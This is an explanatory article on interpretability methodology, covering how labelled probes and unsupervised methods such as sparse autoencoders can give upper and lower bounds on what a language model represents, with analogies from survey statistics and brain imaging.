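# Upper and lower bounds on what a neural network represents: how to build them and what they show

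## What it means to bound a representation from above and below

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, including how strongly a network represents some property of its input, such as the grammatical role of a word, the location of a city or the truth of a sentence. Researchers can't measure that strength directly, so they often estimate it twice. They train one method on human-labelled examples and treat its score as an upper bound, then run another method without labels and treat its score as a lower bound. Concluding that the actual strength lies between the two scores is a bracketing argument. Survey statistics and brain imaging used such arguments earlier, and the conditions that make them work are easier to see in those fields.

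### Looking for truth inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, so anything the model computes about a sentence on the way to its answer has to pass through these numbers.

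In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether LLaMA-2 models represent the truth or falsity of a sentence. They wrote sentences that were clearly true or false, about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They then recorded the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence, where the model has already processed every word.

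A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such activations, with labels, to predict a property. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and converts it into a probability that the sentence is true. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. A "truth direction" is one along which true sentences are separated from false ones.

In probing, researchers start with a concept and look for evidence of it in the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast this with taking the network apart first and then asking what the parts do. Many single neurons, the obvious candidates for parts, seemed to respond to several kinds of input at once, which led researchers to develop sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network, which researchers train without labels to reconstruct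 each activation from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction and, on any given token, a strength. The training doesn't use any information about which sentences are true, so researchers check afterwards whether some latent is active on true sentences and inactive on false ones.

Probes and SAEs concern what an outsider can read from an activation, which may be more than the model uses. To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene. In an ablation, they replace part of the activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as an average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. If a model classifies sentences as true or false just as well after researchers ablate its truth direction, it does not rely on that direction for the task. In a related experiment, Marks and Tegmark used two prompts, one ending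 with the question of whether it is true that Chicago is in Canada and the other asking the same about Toronto. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the output moved towards "TRUE". The copies that mattered fell into three groups, one of which was over the end of the sentence and its punctuation. They took that group to hold the sentence's truth value.

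Tracking truth can plausibly help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer stretch of training, it came to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of later text. This could explain why activations contain something truth-like, but how much they contain is harder to determine.

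### A bracket that holds by logic alone

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people a yes-or-no question. Eighty answer, and 60 of those say yes. If everyone had answered, the number saying yes would be 60 if the other 20 all said no, and 80 if they all said yes. The share of all 100 who would say yes therefore lies between 60% and 80%, whatever kind of people the other 20 are. This assumes only that each of the 20 has an answer and that the 80 gave theirs correctly.

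Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, states the general rule. The share of yes in the whole group splits into two parts:

P(yes) = P(yes | answered) × P(answered) + P(yes | silent) × P(silent)

Here the known part is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The unknown part is 0.20 times a number between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0.60 and 0.80. The width of this interval, 0.20, equals the share of people who did not answer.

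Econometricians use the term partial identification when the data narrow a quantity down to a set of values rather than a single one. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), such bounds appeared almost a century ago, and Manski began studying them systematically in 1989. The interval from 60% to 80% is also sharp, meaning that the evidence rules out none of the values inside it. An interval from 50% to 90% would also contain the right answer, but it would ignore part of what the pollster knows.

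This uncertainty differs from sampling error, which arises because a pollster reaches only some people. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but with 100,000 people, 80,000 answers and 60,000 yeses, the interval still runs from 60% to 80%. To narrow it, the pollster needs a different kind of data, such as answers from some of the people who didn't respond. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) describes the same limit in causal inference, where a quantity may not be uniquely computable from the data even with an unlimited sample.

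In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. It had 1,532 responses from registered voters, a response rate of about 1.4%. The conventional calculation puts Donald Trump at 54.4% against Joe Biden, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who did not respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Even an unlimited number of respondents at the same response rate would not change that 49.3-point margin.

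Assumptions can narrow such an interval. If the pollster in the small example assumes that between 30% and 70% of the silent people would say yes, the range shrinks to 66%–74%. If she assumes that the silent people resemble those who answered, she gets a single number, 75%. But Horowitz and Manski (1995) pointed out that, except in special cases, the data cannot test an assumption strong enough to give a single number. More generally, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

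### The noise ceiling in brain imaging

Brain researchers face a problem closer to the one in interpretability, and they use two estimates that err in opposite directions. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Experimenters show each subject the same images, record a pattern of brain activity for each image, and tabulate how dissimilar every pair of patterns is. A computational model of vision predicts its own table, and its score is the average correlation between that table and each subject's table.

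Even a perfectly correct model would score below 1, because the recordings are noisy and brains differ. To judge a real model, the experimenters need to know what the correct one would score, although nobody has that model. This expected score is called the noise ceiling, and they estimate it in two ways.

Nili and colleagues make an upper and a lower estimate of the average correlation that the correct model would reach with the subjects' tables. For the upper estimate, they average all the subjects' tables and correlate this average with each subject's table. The average includes every subject's noise, so it is overfitted to these subjects and matches them better than the correct model would, which makes the estimate too high. For the lower estimate, they leave out one subject, correlate the average of the others with that subject's table, and repeat this for every subject. This removes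 the overfitting, but the average comes from limited data and still contains the remaining subjects' noise, so the estimate is too low. They also simulated 12 subjects from a table they had chosen, and that table's score fell between the two estimates.

The upper figure is the more certain bound. No table can correlate better with these subjects, on average, than the best-fitting one, so the correct model cannot either. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a later account of the method, calls the upper figure a true upper bound but describes the lower one only as expected to fall below the correct model's performance. The lower figure might exceed that performance with an unlucky set of subjects.

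### The argument in interpretability

In interpretability, the argument is that if a method that uses labels scores U on some property and a method that doesn't use them scores L, then the model represents the property to a degree between L and U. U is the upper estimate, L is the lower estimate, and the single quantity they are both supposed to bound is the target quantity, Q.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) reports two scores that are easy to read as lower and upper bounds on what language models know. The first comes from contrast-consistent search, a method that uses no labels. It pairs each yes-or-no question with both possible answers, then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions opposite and confident probabilities of being true. Averaged over ten datasets and five language models,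 it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, and Burns and colleagues treated this as a ceiling because it used labels. They did not claim that the models' knowledge lies between the two scores.

To get from two such scores to L ≤ Q ≤ U, one needs:

- one target quantity, the same for both estimates;
- a reason why U cannot be too low, that is, below Q;
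- a reason why L cannot be too high, that is, above Q.

The fact that 71.2 is less than 83.7 provides none of these, because the scores would be in the same order if Q were 60 or 95. A value is a bound only if someone has proved, under stated assumptions, which side of the target quantity it lies on. Without that proof it is an estimate, even if it seems natural to call it a floor or a ceiling.

"Floor" and "ceiling" have other uses as well. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) uses "floor" for what a simple description of the input already predicts, and warns that a probe can score below it. This happened with Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe for the black, white and empty squares was 74% accurate, while a predictor that knew only who had placed each disc, and ignored all later flips, reached 80%.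 Garg's ceiling is a true bound. The model computes its activations from the input, so no predictor that uses the activations can do better than the best possible predictor that uses the whole input. For the truth of simple sentences, though, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and so set it to 1, which leaves U unconstrained.

Whether the two figures from Burns and colleagues bound Q from both sides depends on how Q is defined. Suppose Q is the accuracy of the best possible linear reader of the activations. Then 71.2% is a lower bound, apart from sampling error, because a linear reader with that accuracy exists. The labelled probe is also a linear reader, trained on about 600 questions for most datasets, and a better one may exist. Its accuracy is therefore another lower bound, and neither figure gives an upper bound on Q.

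Now let Q be the extent to which the model itself tracks truth. There is now some reason to think that 83.7% is not too low, because a probe trained with labels can use anything in the activations that correlates with truth, whether or not the model uses it to represent truth. (This argument fails if the model stores truth in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover.) But the lower estimate is no longer supported as a lower bound, because a direction found without labels may also track something that only correlates with truth. Each estimate is well supported as a bound, but on a different quantity. Formal candidates for Q, such as mutual information and usable information, exist partly to make researchers state which quantity they mean.

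The target also has to specify which sentences and which layer it covers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as that Paris is not in Australia, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always rated false statements as truer than true ones. This reversal disappeared by the middle layers. An upper estimate from plain sentences and a lower estimate from a mixture of plain and negated ones would therefore not bound the same quantity, even at the same layer of the same model.

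A lower estimate can be too high when the wording of the sentences is enough to predict the answer. Garg trained classifiers on only the letters and words of the sentences that Marks and Tegmark had used. These classifiers reached 97% to 99% on the number comparisons, so a probe's high score there, whether or not it was trained with labels, is little evidence that the model represents truth. Transfer between topics is a stricter test. When Garg trained the text classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations, it scored 49%, which is chance. The published probes reached 97%, so they were reading something from the activations other than the wording of the training sentences.

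Labels can also slip into a method meant to work without them. Contrast-consistent search separates the answers into two groups but does not determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and kept the better score. On 400 test questions, this raises the expected score of a pure-noise direction only from 50% to about 52%, but a systematically backwards direction gets 71% instead of 29%. They sketched a way to choose between the two possibilities without labels, but their reported scores do not use it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which tests a truth axis on fourteen small models, likewise states that pairs of one true and one false sentence determine the axis without labels, but not its sign.

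## Choosing the quantity that both estimates should bound

Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on what it is an estimate of. "How strongly the model represents a property" can mean at least four things:

- the information present, which is how much a perfect reader could learn about the property from the activation;
- the usable information, which is how much the best reader in a stated family, such as all linear probes, could learn from it;
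- the information the model uses, which is a causal effect: how much the output changes when an experimenter changes what the activation carries about the property;
- the property's share of a feature dictionary, which is the fraction of an SAE's latents, or of the activation they rebuild, that belongs to the property.

A labelled probe and an unlabelled latent relate differently to each of these. Suppose a model reads sentences, half true and half false, and a researcher records its activation at the end of each one.

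### Two lower bounds on the information present

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Before anyone looks at the activation, the uncertainty about a property T is its entropy:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

With half the sentences true, this is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(T | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once a reader has seen the activation A and drawn the best possible conclusion from it. The information present is the difference, called the mutual information:

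I(T; A) = H(T) − H(T | A)

The mutual information between T and A is 0 if the activation gives no information about the label and 1 bit if it determines the label. Nobody can compute H(T | A) directly, because that requires the true probability of each label given every possible activation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe still bounds H(T | A).

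For each activation, a probe assigns a probability q to each label. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q for the correct label. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 1 pays 0 bits, one that gives it 1/2 pays 1 bit, and one that gives it 1/8 pays 3. On examples that the probe has not seen in training, the expected cost has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(T | A) + average divergence of q from the true probabilities

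The divergence is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise, so the cross-entropy is never less than H(T | A). Subtracting both from H(T) reverses the inequality:

H(T) − cross-entropy ≤ I(T; A)

The probe's result is therefore a lower bound on the information present, apart from sampling error in the test set. Labels help the researcher find a better q, which raises the bound towards the true value, but no q can raise it above that value. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to estimate this quantity should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. Other researchers prefer simple probes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts how Zhu and Rudzicz used the same split of the cross-entropy in 2020 to connect the two positions.

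An unlabelled feature also gives a lower bound. A latent's strength is some function g of the activation, and the data-processing inequality states that computing a function of something cannot add information about anything else:

I(T; g(A)) ≤ I(T; A)

Anything that can be learned from g(A) can also be learned from A, by computing g(A) first. So the usual pair of estimates gives two lower bounds on the information present and no upper bound.

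Suppose that a linear probe has a held-out cross-entropy of 0.25 bits. The activation then carries at least 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits about truth. Suppose also that an SAE latent is active on 80% of true sentences and 20% of false ones. This leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the latent carries 0.28 bits. If a nonlinear probe on the same activations has a cross-entropy of 0.10 bits, the activation carries at least 0.90 bits. A bracketing argument that placed the information present between 0.28 and 0.75 bits would therefore be wrong, because 0.75 is not an upper bound.

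Two predictors with the same accuracy can carry different numbers of bits about a property. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) applies Fano's inequality to model outputs. For a balanced yes-or-no property, the inequality implies that any predictor that is right 80% of the time carries at least 0.28 bits. A predictor with symmetric errors carries exactly that minimum. A latent that is never active on a false sentence but misses 40% of the true ones is also right 80% of the time, and it carries 0.40 bits.

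### What does bound the information present from above

One upper bound is the entropy of the property, here 1 bit. Another is the information about the property in the model's input, for the same reason that Garg's ceiling is a true bound. For the truth of a plain factual sentence, the two bounds are equal because the wording determines the sentence's label.

The activation might still lose some of this information. Pimentel and colleagues argued that the activations of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, lose none, assuming that no two sentences produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues have since proved a version of that assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). If a developer starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for any finite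 number of steps, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. The researchers found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. Exceptions can arise when developers store a model's numbers at reduced precision or deliberately give two words the same starting vector.

If every prompt has its own activation, a perfect reader could recover the prompt and then judge it. So the information present in the example is 1 bit, and the researcher could have known this before training a probe. It would also be 1 bit in a network with random weights, since the proof covers untrained networks. As Pimentel and colleagues put it, perfect probes would give insights into the language but not into the representations.

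Imperfect probes can rank two representations in the wrong order, because each probe gives only a lower bound on the information present. Pimentel and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's activations and from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations identify the word, so they must carry at least as much information about its part of speech as the fixed vector does. Yet in Basque, where the entropy of the labels was 3.17 bits, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left only 0.29. The probe on BERT did better in five of the eleven languages.

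Other properties are not fully determined by the input, so how much information a representation contains about them depends on the data as well as the model. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one overall effect. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, which is not given in the input. A probe for the total weight explained 64% of its variance on the original data and 40% on data in which sampling noise was the main source of variation. The most that any predictor could explain from the input also fell, from 82% to 47%, so the probe's lower score does not show that the representation got worse. On the original data, the probe recovered 78% of the range between what the simple inputs already predicted and this ceiling, and on the new data it recovered 82%.

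Garg could calculate the exact values of those ceilings because he had generated the data. With real data, a researcher has to train a predictor on the input and use its score as the ceiling. That predictor may also perform worse than the best possible one, in which case its score is only another lower bound.

### Usable information for a stated family of readers

An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, yet it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a quantity that depends on the reader. One first names a family V of allowed readers, for instance all linear probes. H_V(T | A) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that readers in V can reach with the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information,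 also called V-information, is

I_V(A → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | A)

The family V must contain readers that ignore the activation and always give the same probabilities. This condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, ensures that the usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, the usable information equals the mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, as it does when someone decrypts a message. It can also increase through the layers of a network, even though a whole layer can't contain more information than the layer before it. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that linear probes for spoken words did best in the middle layers of a speech model. The layers up to that point had made the words easier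 to separate with a weighted sum, without adding information about them. When Choi and colleagues retrained the rest of the network as a larger probe, it extracted more information than the linear probe did.

A probe trained on labelled data can bound usable information from both sides. On held-out examples, a trained probe from V does no better on average than the best member of V, so its result is a lower bound in expectation. On the training examples, the best-fitting member of V has a cross-entropy no higher than that of the best member overall, which was also a candidate. The training cross-entropy is therefore too low on average, which makes the resulting estimate of usable information an upper bound in expectation. The noise ceiling in brain imaging rests on the same logic.

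The upper estimate is often too loose to be useful. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can usually fit a few hundred training labels perfectly. Its training cross-entropy is then about zero and the upper estimate is 1 bit, a limit that was already known. Xu and colleagues prove a two-sided guarantee that can be used to estimate how many examples might be needed. For linear regression with inputs, targets and weights of length at most 1, it gives a margin at 90% confidence of about 0.45 bits with 10,000 examples and about 0.045 bits with a million. These are worst-case margins, and the actual error may be much smaller.

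In the running example, 0.75 bits is a lower bound on what linear probes can use. The nonlinear probe's 0.90 bits does not contradict any upper bound on that quantity, because the nonlinear probe is outside the family of linear probes. The latent's 0.28 bits is relevant only if the chosen family includes a reader that checks whether the latent is active and gives 80/20 odds accordingly. Researchers therefore need to choose the family before they see the results.

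The quantity can also depend on how much data the reader has learned from. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define Bayesian mutual information as the reduction in cross-entropy that the activation gives a reader with certain prior beliefs and a certain number of labelled examples. It can be negative, because the activation can make the reader's predictions worse. Suppose a reader believes that two coins land the same way two times in three, when in fact they are fair and independent. Seeing one coin raises the reader's cross-entropy on the other from 1 bit to 1.085 bits. With very few labelled examples, probes on BERT likewise predicted grammatical labels worse than a reader that ignored the activation. As the number of examples grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches the usable information for the reader's family, under conditions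 stated in the paper. In this framework, two probes of the same form therefore estimate different quantities if they are trained on different numbers of examples.

### When a labelled estimate limits what the model uses

Many researchers care less about what information an outsider could read from an activation than about how the model uses that information. A labelled estimate could still be useful as a limit on what the model uses, because a model can't use information that isn't there. Karim and colleagues make this precise for a chain that runs from the property to the prompt, to the activation and then to the output. By the data-processing inequality, the output can't carry more information about the property than the activation does.

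This holds only if every route from the prompt to the output passes through the measured activations. That is true of the final layer at the position where the model produces its answer, which is where Karim and colleagues measured, but not of a single token in a middle layer, because later tokens can take information from other positions. Marks and Tegmark's copying experiment, for example, found three separate groups of activations that affected the answer. A researcher can include all these routes by measuring every position in a layer, but those activations together contain all the information in the prompt, so the limit for the truth of a plain sentence is again 1 bit.

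Even where the limit holds, it applies to the true mutual information, which a probe may underestimate. If the linear probe's estimate is 0.75 bits, the model's answers could carry 0.90 bits, because the layers between the activation and the answer are nonlinear and may use information the probe missed.

Comparing a probe with the model's output can show that information was lost before the output, but only if the probe carries more information about the property than the output does. Karim and colleagues gave models prompts that assign values to names, followed by filler text and a question about one of the values. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, often chose a wrong value. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. In the running example, if the model answered correctly 80% of the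 time with symmetric errors, its answers would carry 0.28 bits. A final-layer probe showing 0.75 bits would then prove that at least 0.47 bits were lost between that layer and the output.

Karim and colleagues call the information in the output "used", but this is a weaker claim than saying that the information causally affects the output. A model might answer correctly about truth because it relies on a feature of the wording that correlates with truth. Showing that it relies on truth itself requires an intervention. The result of an intervention is also in different units, such as percentage points of accuracy, so a probe's result in bits and an ablation's result in percentage points can't be upper and lower bounds on the same quantity.

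Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports cases where interventions worked and decoders failed. He averaged the difference between activations on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving the past tense of a verb, and prompts without them. Adding this vector to the activations can make a model perform the task. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this worked even though the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to earlier layers, could not decode the answer at any layer. A small nonlinear probe decoded it in 5 of those 10. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) takes the other 5 as evidence that a representation can affect behaviour even when no tested probe can decode it. These 5 cases are weaker evidence about what a model uses on its own, because Nadaf added the vector himself and counted any accuracy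 above 10% as success. The vector also seems to carry an instruction to do the task, whereas the decoders were tested on the answer.

A better-founded limit comes from giving the probe exactly the same architecture as the component that reads the activations, as *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes. V is then the set of functions that the component could compute with any weights. The component with its actual weights is one member of V, so it can't extract more than I_V.

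They applied the principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. Their probe had the same form as one head, with new weights trained to reconstruct each sentence's syntax tree. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its tree on average, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT. An older kind of probe, more restricted than a real head, extracted only 23 bits. The new probe could not extract most of the information from an untrained network of the same design, so this quantity does distinguish a trained model from a random one.

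The limit may be far above actual use. When Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's own heads with their learned weights, none produced a pattern that closely resembled a syntax tree. Syntax might be spread over several heads, or the heads might not use it much. The upper bound on use is I_V, the value with the best possible weights, but the 28.0 bits came from one round of training. That figure is therefore a lower estimate of the upper bound, and a bracketing argument needs some reason to think that the training came close to the best weights. The bound also applies to only one head, and later layers might extract more.

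### The share of a feature dictionary

A dictionary share is easy to calculate. If 40 of an SAE's 16,000 latents respond to truth, the share is 0.25%. One can also weight each latent by how much of the activation it reconstructs. Neither number measures how much information the activation carries about truth, since a single latent might be enough to tell whether a statement is true.

The share also depends on the SAE. Leask and colleagues, as discussed by Lin and Liu (2026) in *Position*, found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, give a more general reason. Several different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well with about as few active entries, and the training objective doesn't favour any one of them. A share is therefore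 well defined for a particular dictionary, but treating it as a statement about the model requires assuming that the dictionary matches features the model really has. Without that assumption, a labelled probe can't bound the share from above, because nothing connects the probe's score to how an SAE divides up its latents.

### Stating the quantity and its assumptions

Both *Position* papers argue that interpretability research often leaves such assumptions unstated. Lin and Liu compare the field with econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to say what would have to be true for their data to reveal it. They want interpretability papers that make causal claims to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they selected had a section on such assumptions, and two coders who then examined 30 papers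 also found none. Depending on how strictly they are counted, 19 to 26 of the 30 used a measure of success, such as an ablation effect, in place of an argument for the assumptions. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and they often disagreed, so the range is rough. Their failure to find such sections means only that the abstracts didn't mention any.

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the exact quantity they want to estimate (the estimand), the interventions that the claim covers, and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. If a probe predicts from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, since it could carry some other concept that leads to refusal. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of roughly half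 could suggest more than the method had established. They based this partly on verbs such as "encodes", which authors use in different senses, so some of those claims may have been meant modestly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the underlying statistical point that no amount of data can separate two hypotheses that predict the same observations.

When the quantity to be bounded is a causal effect, its definition has to specify the interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) expresses such an effect as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 tests a milder claim than swapping each with probability 0.5. If the number of tests is fixed in advance at 738 and the tests are drawn randomly, the measured average is within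 0.05 of the true one with at least 95% confidence. A larger sample narrows that margin but gives no information about interventions outside the stated distribution.

For the running example, a usable statement might be: "Q is the amount of information about truth, in bits, that linear probes can use from layer 12 at the final punctuation mark of unnegated sentences about cities." A reader can then check whether both estimates are estimates of Q, and whether each one bounds it from above or below.

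In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding proposes three criteria for when part of a model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding measures the information with the same lower bound from a probe's cross-entropy. To test whether the model uses it, she asks whether performance suffers when an intervention removes the information but leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the model reads the activation, so the intervention has to remove the information for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the model.

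Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The model's activation then represents the word's part of speech incorrectly, and a probe trained on correct labels would lose accuracy on such a word if it decoded the activation faithfully. Similarly, when a model is mistaken about a fact, a probe that tracks what the model treats as true will disagree with the label, and its score will fall even if the model represents its mistaken view clearly. A researcher therefore also has to decide whether T is what is true or what the model treats as true, because labels taken from the world measure only the former.

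## Making the upper estimate with a labelled probe

A bracketing argument fails if the upper estimate is below the target quantity Q, whereas an estimate far above Q only makes the interval wide. Scores that are too low are therefore the more serious error here, although much of the literature on probes is about scores that are too high. The same few choices cause both errors.

### Five choices that move the score

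The first step is to choose the labels, because they define the property. Linear probes on Othello-GPT did poorly when researchers labelled each disc as black or white, but did well when they labelled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is how the network keeps track of the board.

A probe's score can also depend on where its training labels come from. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. Their score measures how well a probe picks out the bad answers, with 0 for chance and 1 for the best possible ranking. They tried two automatic graders for labelling the training answers as good or bad. On long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained and tested with the same grader scored 0.39. Probes trained with the other grader, a language model acting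 as a judge, scored −0.08 on the same test.

The researcher must also choose where to read the activations. In the same study, on data like the training data, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.58 and one on the last layer scored 0.52, averaged over two models. When Stacey and colleagues trained the probes on a different kind of task, the scores fell to 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of an answer, instead of using only the last one, barely changed the score on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57) but raised it from 0.09 to 0.25 after the change of task. A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best test score also inflates that score slightly by chance, and can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate validation data.

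Enlarging the family of readers cannot lower the best achievable score, because the larger family contains every reader in the smaller one. But with limited training data, the probe a researcher gets from the larger family may be worse. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of models trained on genomes, used both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer of 256 units on 143 combinations of model and task. The nonlinear probes scored only 0.011 higher on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.964.

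Regularisation constrains a probe so that it doesn't fit accidents of its training data, for example by penalising large weights or narrowing its hidden layer. Too much regularisation stops the probe from detecting information that is present. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model from 2018. When they cut a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%. The smaller probe was much worse at memorising, a difference that part-of-speech accuracy alone doesn't show.

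Finally, the researcher chooses the test examples. A random split of one dataset usually gives the highest score, because the test examples share topics and wording with the training examples. Data from another source usually give a lower score. The appropriate test depends on which sentences Q covers.

### Why a score can be too high

A probe's expected score on new examples cannot overstate the information present, for the reason given in the previous section, but it can overstate how much of the work the model has done rather than the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an article that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, compares this with photography. Training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise them.

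Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself. In their main task, the probe gave each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For a control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags. A probe can predict them only by recognising the word from the activation and memorising its tag, which also works on new sentences as long as the words have appeared before. They defined

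selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent, include these:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

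The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its own capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular form of regularisation at the time, but it didn't make this probe more selective.

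Selectivity can warn that a probe may be memorising, but it can't be used to correct the probe's score. A selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of the accuracy come from the model, because a probe that could memorise random tags may still have read the real ones from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also objected that a lookup table storing each word's tag gets the best possible score on the control task, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They added that the control task removes ambiguity, since "love" is either always a noun or always a verb.

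In at least one case, selectivity gave a misleading ranking. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. An activation that clearly identifies the word makes any labelling based on words easier to learn.

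Researchers still use control tasks, which the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. They now also design these tasks around the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by working out the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Probes are scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on the study's Llama model and 0.263 on its Qwen model.

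A surface cue that correlates with the label can also raise a probe's score. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe may have identified words more easily there and predicted each word's usual tag. If so, the higher accuracy would not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

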